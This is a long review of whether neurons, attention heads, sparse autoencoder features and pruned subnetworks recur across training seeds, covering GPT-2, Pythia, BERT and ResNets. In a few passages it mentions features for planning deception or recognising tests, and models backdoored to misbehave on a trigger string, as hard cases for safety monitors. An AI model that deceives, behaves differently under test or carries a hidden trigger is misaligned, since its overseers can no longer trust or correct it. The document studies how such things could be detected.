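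Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally strongly on, as one would expect of a detector for a single thing, while the inputs to non-universal neurons follow something close to a bell curve. Universal neurons also have larger weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of importance because weight decay penalizes large weights. The sign isn't very reliable, since most of the neurons they found with the very largest weights were relatively uninteresting ones that respond to the start of a text.

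In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the scores of a coherent set of possible next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Those that lower the scores are active more often when the next token is actually in the set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several imperfect neurons, some raising and others lowering the scores of the same kind of token, together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them.

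A few neurons control the model's confidence. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. A neuron can write a large vector in a direction that barely affects any token's score, and the rescaling then shrinks everything else. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. If the neuron's output halves both scores, that probability falls to 88%, but the ranking stays the same. Other neurons switch off attention heads by making them attend to the first token of the text, from which the heads copy very little. Comparing heads alone would therefore miss that a head's behaviour can depend on a neuron in an earlier layer.

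### Does removing them do more damage?

A later study of GPT-2 small followed five runs through training and measured correlations between neurons on 5 million tokens. At the same 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, and more than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Fewer persisted in the early-middle layers. The smaller sample matters most for rare features, because the correlations of a neuron that responds to one token in a million would depend on about 5 activations, compared with about 100 in the text that Gurnee and colleagues used.

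Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the non-universal ones. If that holds up, the parts that recur are the important ones, at least among neurons. But the result has several weaknesses, including the number of neurons the experiment removed.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so a universal share of 5.71% means about 2,100 universal neurons and 34,800 others. The study describes zeroing all of the others. Taken literally, this would mean the model predicts text nearly as well after losing 94% of its neurons without retraining, which is hard to believe. The experiment may have zeroed neurons in one layer at a time, leaving the other eleven feed-forward blocks intact, or it may have zeroed equal numbers of each kind. It is unclear which was done, and the conclusion depends on it. Suppose that zeroing 100 universal neurons raises the loss by 0.10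 nats and zeroing 100 others raises it by 0.01. Each universal neuron then matters ten times as much on average, but if the effects are additive, zeroing all the universal neurons would raise the loss by about 2.1 nats and zeroing all the others would raise it by about 3.5.

The effect was also by far the largest in the first layer. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that many early universal neurons identify the current word, including its variants with different capitalization and spacing. They describe these neurons as extending the model's representation of each token. Every later layer uses that representation, so damage to it spreads through the whole network. The first-layer effect can also dominate an average. If zeroing a layer's universal neurons raised the loss by 6 nats in the first layer and by 0.05 nats in each of the other eleven, the average would be 0.55 nats, about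 eleven times the effect in a typical layer. Universal neurons may still matter more than others in the later layers, but the overall gap is a poor measure of how much more. The median layer, or the average without the first, would be more informative.

A small number of neurons could be responsible for the damage, even within one layer. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin et al. (2026) masked a sparse set of critical neurons in models with around 70 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks they tried. If the universal group in GPT-2 small includes a few neurons like these, removing the whole group would be very harmful even if most of its members did almost nothing.

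Replacing activations with zero can't easily explain why removing non-universal neurons seemed harmless, because it should exaggerate the damage. A non-universal neuron's activation may normally be well away from zero, so zeroing it also adds an artificial disturbance. Universal neurons are usually off, so zeroing them changes little except when they detect something. GPT-2 is still an awkward model for this method. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero ablation with mean ablation on tests of grammar. For most of the models, the damage from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 across the tests, but for GPT-2 it was 0.541, and GPT-2's average activations were often far from zero.

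In the same experiment, mean-ablating the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so ablation results need to be compared with a control group. For universal neurons, a good control would be non-universal neurons from the same layer with equally large weights. Without that control, the damage from ablating universal neurons may have more to do with the size of their weights than with whether they recur.

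The neuron result, if sound, counts against extending the claim about attention heads to every kind of component. It wouldn't refute the claim itself, because this experiment removed neurons in groups, including near-duplicates, rather than one at a time. Both patterns could hold in the same network.

### Neurons without a counterpart

Some non-universal neurons narrowly miss the threshold and have a recognizable partner in other runs. Each of the others could be noise that training never removed, could be one of many neurons that jointly represent something, or could represent a feature that another run spreads over several neurons.

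A search for matching single neurons can miss a perfectly reproducible feature just because one run spreads it across several neurons. Suppose a neuron in one run carries only that feature, while each neuron that carries it in another run also carries four unrelated features of equal strength. The best single neuron in the second run will have a correlation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the original neuron, which is too low to count as a match. But if 16 neurons carry the feature, each with a different set of four others, their average will have a correlation of 0.89 with the original neuron, which shows that the second run has the feature too.

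The inputs to non-universal neurons have a bell-shaped distribution, but this doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a sum of many small, unrelated contributions and a random mix of a layer's activity would both produce it. A better test would be to predict the neuron's activation from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other run's layer. If the prediction succeeds, the other run has the same information in another form. If it fails, and removing the neuron changes nothing even on the text where it is most active, the neuron is probably noise. A neuron that can't be predicted but does affect behaviour would be the worrying case for safety.

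There is some evidence that training runs have more in common than their matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons promoting particular tokens become more common after about the middle of the network, and neurons suppressing them become much more common at the very end. This pattern is nearly the same in every seed, even though about 99% of neurons have no close counterpart.

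### Larger models

Large language models are rarely released in versions trained from different random seeds. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) instead compared similarly sized models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5), at sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's closest match in the other model. This rule needs no minimum correlation, but it allows each neuron only one partner. If one model has three near-copies of a neuron and another has two, at least one copy goes unmatched.

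The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The total rises 50-fold from the smallest models to the largest, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. The number of Rosetta neurons would then grow by a factor of 7 to 15, and their share of all neurons would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the trend in trained ones. However, these models differ in data and design as well as seed, and the shares aren't comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

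Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each one helps to reduce the loss, and let importance fall with rank r as r^(−β), with β above 1. If sᵣ is how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature r, and N is the number of neurons, the network solves

maximize Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where wᵣ is the feature's importance and κ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This gives sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the 10th feature gets a score of 99, the 50th gets 3, and features beyond the 100th share neurons with many others. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), so with β = 2 a network needs four times as many neurons to isolate about twice as many features. Neurons dominated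 by one feature are easy to match between models, while each model mixes the remaining features in its own way.

On this account, reproducible neurons hold the most important features, the reverse of the attention-head claim. But the link between reproducibility and importance is an assumption of the model. The supporting tests measure how many neurons match and how selective they are, and don't show how much damage removing them would do. Features behind rare harmful behaviours would probably rank low in importance, and so sit in mixed neurons that differ between runs.

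Some of these features could have recurring neurons in larger models. Across the Pythia models, which all had the same training data, Rosetta neurons in larger models responded more to specialized text such as code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues used one of them, from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 from random selection. This compares only one neuron of each kind, and JavaScript is far more common in training text than most of the behaviours that a safety monitor would need to detect.

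## Sparse autoencoder features that change with the seed

In the studies of heads and neurons, the language model changed from run to run. In most studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the model is fixed, so all the SAEs are trained on the same activations and only the SAE's seed varies. If two SAEs learn different dictionaries of features, the difference comes either from SAE training or from something in the activations that an SAE can describe in more than one way.

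### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Let h be a model's activations at one token, for example the 768 numbers in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The SAE's encoder turns h into a list z with one activation per feature, and its decoder turns z back into an estimate ĥ:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f keeps the activations from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

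L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, with strength α, penalizes codes that aren't sparse. In the original design, R(z) is the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). The popular TopK design drops this term and instead keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

A dictionary usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions, so very different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Training starts from random directions and ends at one of these dictionaries, and nothing in the loss pushes different seeds toward the same one.

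### How many features come back

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) paired the features of two SAEs trained with different seeds one-to-one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder weights. It counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia, 42% were. Among nine SAEs trained on that Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

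The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more features be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Some features without a partner still had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher using a different seed would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

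Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its features i from the other 95:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a feature j such that cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ≥ 0.7) / 95

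where e is a feature's decoder direction. A feature is stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which means finding it in 91 or more of the other SAEs. It is unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, or 4 SAEs. By this measure 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable and the rest fell in between.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, compared with 30% and 42% in Paulo and Belrose's work. Much of the gap probably comes from the method, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, let several features share a partner, and used a dictionary an eighth of the size of the one for Llama. The matches aren't due to chance, however. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries before matching them, and no pair reached 0.7.

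All three teams trained their SAEs on the data in the same order for every seed. As Lim and colleagues point out, this likely makes the dictionaries easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree less.

Longer training removes only part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off near 8%.

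They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, so the stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned in training and can't come from the SAE alone. Researchers commonly check a feature by having one language model write an explanation of it and another use that explanation to predict where the feature fires. Features of the random network could still score well on this check, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a feature would appear again with another seed.

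### Removing the unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by deleting random groups of them from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features fire less often, on about 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one.

The extra unstable features more than make up for each one firing less often. With N = 400, for example, the test removes either 400 stable features, which together fire about 1.8 times per token, or 1,600 unstable ones, which together fire about 2.9 times. Those are about a twentieth of the stable features in the dictionary and nearly all the unstable ones. Removing the unstable features barely changed reconstruction quality and had only a modest effect on next-token loss, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.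 Because the test removes features in groups, duplicates can't easily hide a feature's importance, as they can hide a head's when researchers ablate one head at a time.

Unstable features mostly respond to the surface of the text, such as capital letters, punctuation and words that begin with "wr" or "Tor". Stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and topics, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features using the explanations alone with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

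So for GPT-2, the features that vary with the seed are generally those that matter least for predicting ordinary text. This agrees with the evidence on neurons but goes against the claim about attention heads.

### One plane, two sets of axes

An unstable feature could be noise or one of several equally good descriptions of something real. Suppose the activations use every direction in a plane about equally, so no pair of axes describes them better than another. One run learns features at 0° and 90°, and another learns features at 50° and 140°. The feature at 0° has a cosine of 0.64 with the other run's first feature and −0.77 with its second. The second isn't a match because SAE activations can't be negative, so a feature can't replace one that points the other way. The best match is therefore 0.64, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so the feature counts as missing from the second run.

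The features from each run still span the whole plane. The direction at 0° equals 0.64 times the second run's first axis minus 0.77 times its second. A real SAE would need another feature, pointing opposite to that second axis, to represent the negative term. The threshold can also count one axis as a match and reject the other when both turned by the same angle. The first run's feature at 90° is only 40° from its nearest counterpart, so its cosine is 0.77 and it counts as a match.

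Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. They found that groups of unstable features effectively occupy about 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large groups of stable features. The individual unstable features changed with the seed, but the region they occupied stayed largely the same. The main directions of one seed's unstable group described other seeds' unstable groups almost as well as those groups' own main directions did.

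They then built an artificial case with known features. It had 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of 8 features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 features in general directions almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The region that the SAEs learned for the features in the plane still overlapped between seeds more than expected by chance.

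This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but the free choice of axes may not fully explain the instability. If twenty directions are spread evenly around a plane, neighboring ones are only 18° apart, so if two SAEs had each learned such a set, every feature would have had a near-perfect match in the other SAE. The low score suggests that the learned features bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

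GPT-2 is also much more complex than a plane. The region there covers about 500 of 768 dimensions, or 65%, and two random 500-dimensional subspaces of that space would already overlap by about 65%. The agreement between seeds on the main directions is therefore better evidence than the overlap of the whole regions, but even perfect agreement about 500 dimensions wouldn't show which concepts lie in them. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

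Lim and colleagues found that, in SAEs on small Pythia models and GPT-2, features with close neighbours in the dictionary reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose axes. A stable feature and its best match fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03. The stable features therefore seem to be the same features in each run, rather than lucky matches with other features nearby, but this leaves open how much of the instability elsewhere comes from the choice of axes.

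### When the most damaging features are the least stable

One recent result seems to support the idea that the least reproducible parts matter most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models and ranked each feature by how much the loss rose when they set only that feature to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The results were equally extreme in four other models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

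The cause was one direction in the activations. Many language models produce enormous values at a few tokens, often at the start of a text. These values are connected to attention sinks, tokens that receive the attention a head doesn't use elsewhere. As a result, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 at the layer studied, and 99.9% in Qwen. An SAE has to reproduce this direction, but it can do so in countless ways.

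A sparse autoencoder can represent a direction most simply with a single feature that points along it. Two features that each point 80° away from the direction, on opposite sides, can reconstruct it just as well. To reproduce a value of 1, each needs an activation of about 2.9, and their sideways parts cancel exactly. If a researcher removes one feature, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, and the squared error rises from 0 to 8.3. Removing both gives an error of only 1, because only the original signal is missing. Training with another seed can produce a pair whose sideways parts are perpendicular to those of the first pair, in which case each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with either feature in the first pair.

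The choice between features like these is arbitrary, so they change with the seed. They look important because removing one leaves the others unbalanced. Most of the measured damage comes from giving later layers false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features perpendicular to the large direction in GPT-2, this caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole features.

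Only about 1% of the features in each dictionary are of this kind, but in the most affected models they fill the top of the ranking. To remove them, Delisle and Tan subtracted the large direction before training and added it back afterwards. The share of the top 50 features that recurred then rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen. GPT-2's new top features were individually much less important, raising the loss by an average of 0.014 nats, compared with 0.097 before.

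Changing the ablation method could also reverse the conclusion about whether important features are reproducible, even with the same SAEs. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's activation with random values from its normal range. Only 4% of the top 50 features recurred when they did this at every token, compared with 83% when they did it only at tokens where the feature was already active.

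Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more reproducible in every model, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. This agrees with the masking test, but the effect is much weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues may have avoided the problem partly because they removed features in groups, so that many features that cancel each other were removed together, and partly because they rescaled the activations before training.

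The same thing could happen with attention heads. If the outputs of two heads largely cancel, removing either alone will do more harm than removing both, and another training run might balance the two differently. Bali and colleagues removed heads only one at a time, so their result can't rule this out.

### Does low average impact mean low safety relevance?

The masking test measures loss on ordinary web text, so it can miss a strong effect on rare inputs. An average over the roughly 1,600 unstable features could also hide a few that matter a great deal.

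Rarity isn't the main difference between unstable and stable features, though. Unstable features fire on about one token in 550 on average, which isn't especially rare. Firing frequency also predicts stability only weakly. Lim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61, meaning that ranking features by frequency puts a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 61% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched features that fired more often than the features all their SAEs shared.

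How much the reconstruction worsens when a feature is removed, measured only on tokens where the feature fires, predicted stability better, with an AUROC of 0.80. This most likely means that unstable features contribute less even when they are active. If so, their low average impact is not just a result of firing rarely. But Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in their 1.31 million test tokens, so this evidence doesn't cover features that fire on fewer than one token in 13,000, which would matter most for very rare behaviour.

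In their review of interpretability for safety, Barez and colleagues say that frequent and clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. This is awkward for safety because a feature for planning a deception or recognizing a test would probably be both rare and context-specific.

A concept can also be too rare for an SAE to learn with any seed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE for bird photographs that never learned a feature for purple underparts, because very few of the birds had them. Comparing seeds can't reveal a gap like this, since every dictionary would lack the feature. If many SAEs all lack a feature for some harmful behaviour, the reason may only be that the behaviour was missing from their training text.

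A feature that responds to the surface of the text is not necessarily harmless. If an attacker trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain odd string appeared in its input, the feature that detects the string would look like those that respond to "wr" or "Tor". Telling them apart would require activating the feature and observing what the model does. None of these reproducibility experiments did this for harmful behaviour, so they support the view that unstable features matter little for performance but provide almost no evidence about safety.

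### What more reproducible dictionaries cost

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency between runs. They report that carefully designed TopK SAEs can reach 0.80 on their measure, the average similarity of matched features. But consistency can't be the only goal. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives essentially the same answer every time, but there is no reason to expect each direction to stand for one concept. A method can also be consistent because it always misses the same things.

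The most obvious way to make SAE features more reproducible is to train on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to its final level at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features had a strict match in the dictionary trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features are reproducible.

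These figures compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not with different seeds, and they may overstate how well features reproduce across seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights, and SAEs with independent starting weights would probably agree less.

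Changing the sparsity rule has a larger effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on GPT-2 with the same dictionary size:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
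| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The older L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. It could therefore miss the rare features that a safety researcher is looking for.

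Making features more reproducible may require less of a trade-off than that. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of all features that recurred in another run rose from 46% to 57%, and the share of the top 50 features that did so rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity. The penalty favours features that align with a signal, because a misaligned feature needs a larger activation to contribute as much. Even with the penalty, more than 40% of features had no match in the other run.

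Penalizing the SAE's weights can make more features recur across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The share of features still in use that recurred under a strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty also left only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features in use. That makes about 600 shared features (35% of 1,699), up from at most about 330, which is a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest.

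Jedryszek and Crook tried to steer the model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. This succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the surviving features, compared with 6.3% with features from the ordinary SAE. These rates cover only features with a valid automatic explanation, which were 185 of the 300 sampled from the penalized SAE and all 300 from the ordinary one. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and they warn that losing so many features limits the method where coverage matters.

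A third approach is to combine several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two standard tests of interpretability and slightly worse on two others that measure how precisely one can edit a model through its features. The main drawback is the computation needed to train several SAEs, though a modest number seems to be enough.

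This selection rule may also discard features that matter for safety, since it drops those that appear with only a few seeds. One could keep every distinct feature instead, but the pool would grow quickly. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about 35% of the features in the ninth SAE were still new, and each earlier SAE must have added at least as large a share. A pool of all nine would therefore hold at least 3.8 times as many features as a single SAE, and researchers would have to work out which of the additional ones are meaningful.

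Researchers who only want to know which features to trust can use less compute by predicting stability from a single SAE. Lim and colleagues did this with six statistics, including how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is and how strongly it fires, and achieved an AUROC of 0.87. A predictor fitted on the 70-million-parameter Pythia worked almost as well on models of 160 and 410 million parameters. On GPT-2 it first did worse than chance, because one of the statistics varied 142 times as much there, but it reached 0.77 after rescaling. The predictor can flag features that may depend on the seed, but it can't recover features that the SAE missed because of its seed.

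## What pruning shows about parts that differ between runs

Researchers usually prune networks to make them smaller, but in 2020 two teams also compared pruning results across training runs. In image classifiers, the layers that differed most between runs were among the easiest to delete. In a language model, however, the set of parts worth keeping changed with the seed, which makes it hard to say which parts are important. Both teams used networks that are small by current standards, and later work changes how to interpret both results.

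### Layers that are unique to each network

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, at many depths and widths. A ResNet consists of residual units, each of which computes an update f and adds it to a running vector x, much as the layers of a transformer add to the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

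They used CKA to compare every pair of layers, with ten seeds for each design. In the wide or deep networks, a long stretch of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. They call this stretch the block structure, and it mostly appears in the later layers.

Inside the block, the activations vary mostly along one direction, their first principal component, which passes almost unchanged from layer to layer. Removing that direction from the activations made the block nearly disappear.

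In smaller networks without a block, each layer resembled the corresponding layer in other runs. The larger networks developed a block in every run, though its size and position varied. The representations inside the block differed greatly between runs, while the layers outside it were still somewhat similar.

The block seems to be a sign of excess capacity. It appeared as networks grew, but it also appeared in narrower networks when the researchers kept the design fixed and cut the amount of training data. So it depends on the network's size relative to its task. The accuracy figures also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, increasing the depth from 44 to 164 layers raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.4%.

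Two tests suggest that the layers in the block contribute little to classifying images. The first uses linear probes, simple classifiers that each try to predict an image's class from one layer's activations. A probe's accuracy shows how easily the class can be read from that layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside the block in networks that had one.

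For the second test, the researchers deleted residual units one at a time, starting from the end of each of the network's three stages, and left the connections around them in place. Deleting units from the middle stage barely changed accuracy in networks with a block, but had a larger effect in networks without one. The drop in accuracy varied between seeds and seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

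At face value, this is the opposite of the claim about attention heads, since the least reproducible layers are largely dispensable.

### The deleted layers and the direction they carry

Deleting a residual unit removes its update f but not the vector x, which reaches the next unit through the connection around the deleted one. The direction that is unique to each run is part of x, so it survives the deletion. The test therefore shows that many of the block's updates are redundant, but not that the network could do without that direction.

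The layers may also be less unusual than their CKA scores suggest, because CKA weights high-variance directions so heavily. Suppose two networks share ten directions of variance 1, and each also has one direction of its own with variance 90. Their CKA is 10/(90² + 10), or about 0.001, even though ten of the eleven directions match perfectly. A single high-variance direction could make a whole stretch of layers look unique to its run.

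Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this direction to a small group of images that produce very large activations. In one run of a network of depth 164, these images had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same design they had white ones. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse. Leaving the most extreme 10% of images out of the comparison removed the block in all three runs they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

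So the direction reflects a real property of the data, but which property varies by chance. The direction also seems unnecessary. The researchers trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first principal component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the block without reducing accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and when training data was scarce. Representations also became more similar across runs. These results are better evidence than the deletion test that networks don't need the variable part, but they only show that training can succeed without the direction. A network that has already learned to use it might still depend on it.

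Average accuracy could also hide a drop in accuracy on the few images that produce the direction. If they make up 1% of the test set, a network could misclassify all of them after a deletion and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. Measuring accuracy separately on those images would show whether this happens.

It is unclear how far this extends to language models. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small datasets and caution that language models need separate study because their training data is much larger and more varied. The massive activations that distort sparse autoencoders are similar in that a few inputs produce one dominant direction. But Delisle and Tan compared autoencoders trained on the same model, so their results don't show whether that direction changes when the model itself is retrained.

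### Important heads that change with the seed

BERT is a Google language model that researchers commonly fine-tuned for specific tasks. The base version has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned it on nine language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They used five random seeds per task, which changed the starting weights of the small classifier added on top. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so they could compare heads by number without first matching them across runs.

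To estimate importance, they multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, normally 1, and calculated how sensitive the loss L is to it:

importance of head h = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξₕ|

Suppose turning a head down by 1% raises the loss on some input by 0.002. The head's score on that input is then 0.2, which is also how much the loss would rise if the head were removed completely and the effect stayed proportional. Taking the absolute value stops inputs where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts. The researchers scored the MLPs the same way.

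They then repeatedly pruned the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one MLP, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. Next they pruned only heads, and finally only MLPs. The remaining parts formed a "good" subnetwork for that task and seed.

The heads in these subnetworks varied a lot between seeds. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. For example, if each run keeps half of the 144 heads, two runs will agree by chance on whether to keep about 72 of them. With a kappa of 0.3, they would agree on about 94, leaving about 50 heads that only one run keeps.

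The list of surviving heads changed between runs because most heads had low and nearly equal scores, so removing any one of them would affect the model about equally. Redundancy could add to this. If two heads do the same job, every run would keep one, but which one would depend on the seed. The model would then need the same functions in every run, even though the heads differed.

A head's importance also depends on which other components are left in the model. When the researchers pruned only heads, 22% of the heads remained, compared with 49% when they also pruned MLPs. They suggest that a model with fewer MLPs has to rely more on its heads.

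The lists still shared a stable core. Prasanna and colleagues built smaller subnetworks from only the heads and MLPs that survived pruning with all five seeds. For most tasks, these subnetworks contained about 10% to 26% of the model's weights and lost only about 10 points of performance on average. The lists probably differed mostly in the heads near the cutoff. Comparing the full rankings instead of yes-or-no lists would show how much of the instability comes from the cutoff itself.

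This weakens the case for any fixed list of critical heads, even for copies of a model that share all their pretraining. Bali and colleagues ablated heads in only one run of each design, so if a head's importance depends partly on chance differences between runs, their attention-head correlations are noisier.

### Most subnetworks can learn the task

Prasanna and colleagues also retrained the parts that pruning had discarded. For each "good" subnetwork, they built a "bad" one of the same size from the discarded heads and MLPs plus a random sample of those that pruning had kept. They then reset its weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned it again.

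These subnetworks scored an average of 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as the 0.68 of an older type of network with pretrained word representations. A similar subnetwork with random starting weights scored 0.52, so the discarded parts of BERT still contained a lot of useful information from pretraining. Subnetworks chosen at random mostly did as well as the "good" ones.

The study's title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains much smaller subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can match its performance when trained alone from their original starting weights. If a random choice of heads works about as well, almost any set of that size is a winning ticket.

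The result is different when individual weights are pruned. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) repeatedly removed the smallest weights anywhere in BERT. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the full model scored 82.4%. A winning ticket, the subnetwork left after this pruning, scored 82.6% with 30% of the weights, while a random 30% scored 67.5%. On a test of grammatical judgement, where both subnetworks kept half of the weights, the winning ticket scored 53.8 and the random subnetwork scored 9.6.

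The choice of weights therefore matters much more than the choice of heads. A random set of heads leaves each surviving head intact, while randomly removing 70% of the weights damages every head. Most winning tickets didn't transfer to other tasks, but the ticket found on BERT's own pretraining task, predicting missing words, did. A part's importance therefore depends on the task, the size of the part, and the seed. A ticket's high score doesn't show that pruning with another seed would keep the same weights.

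### What retraining hides

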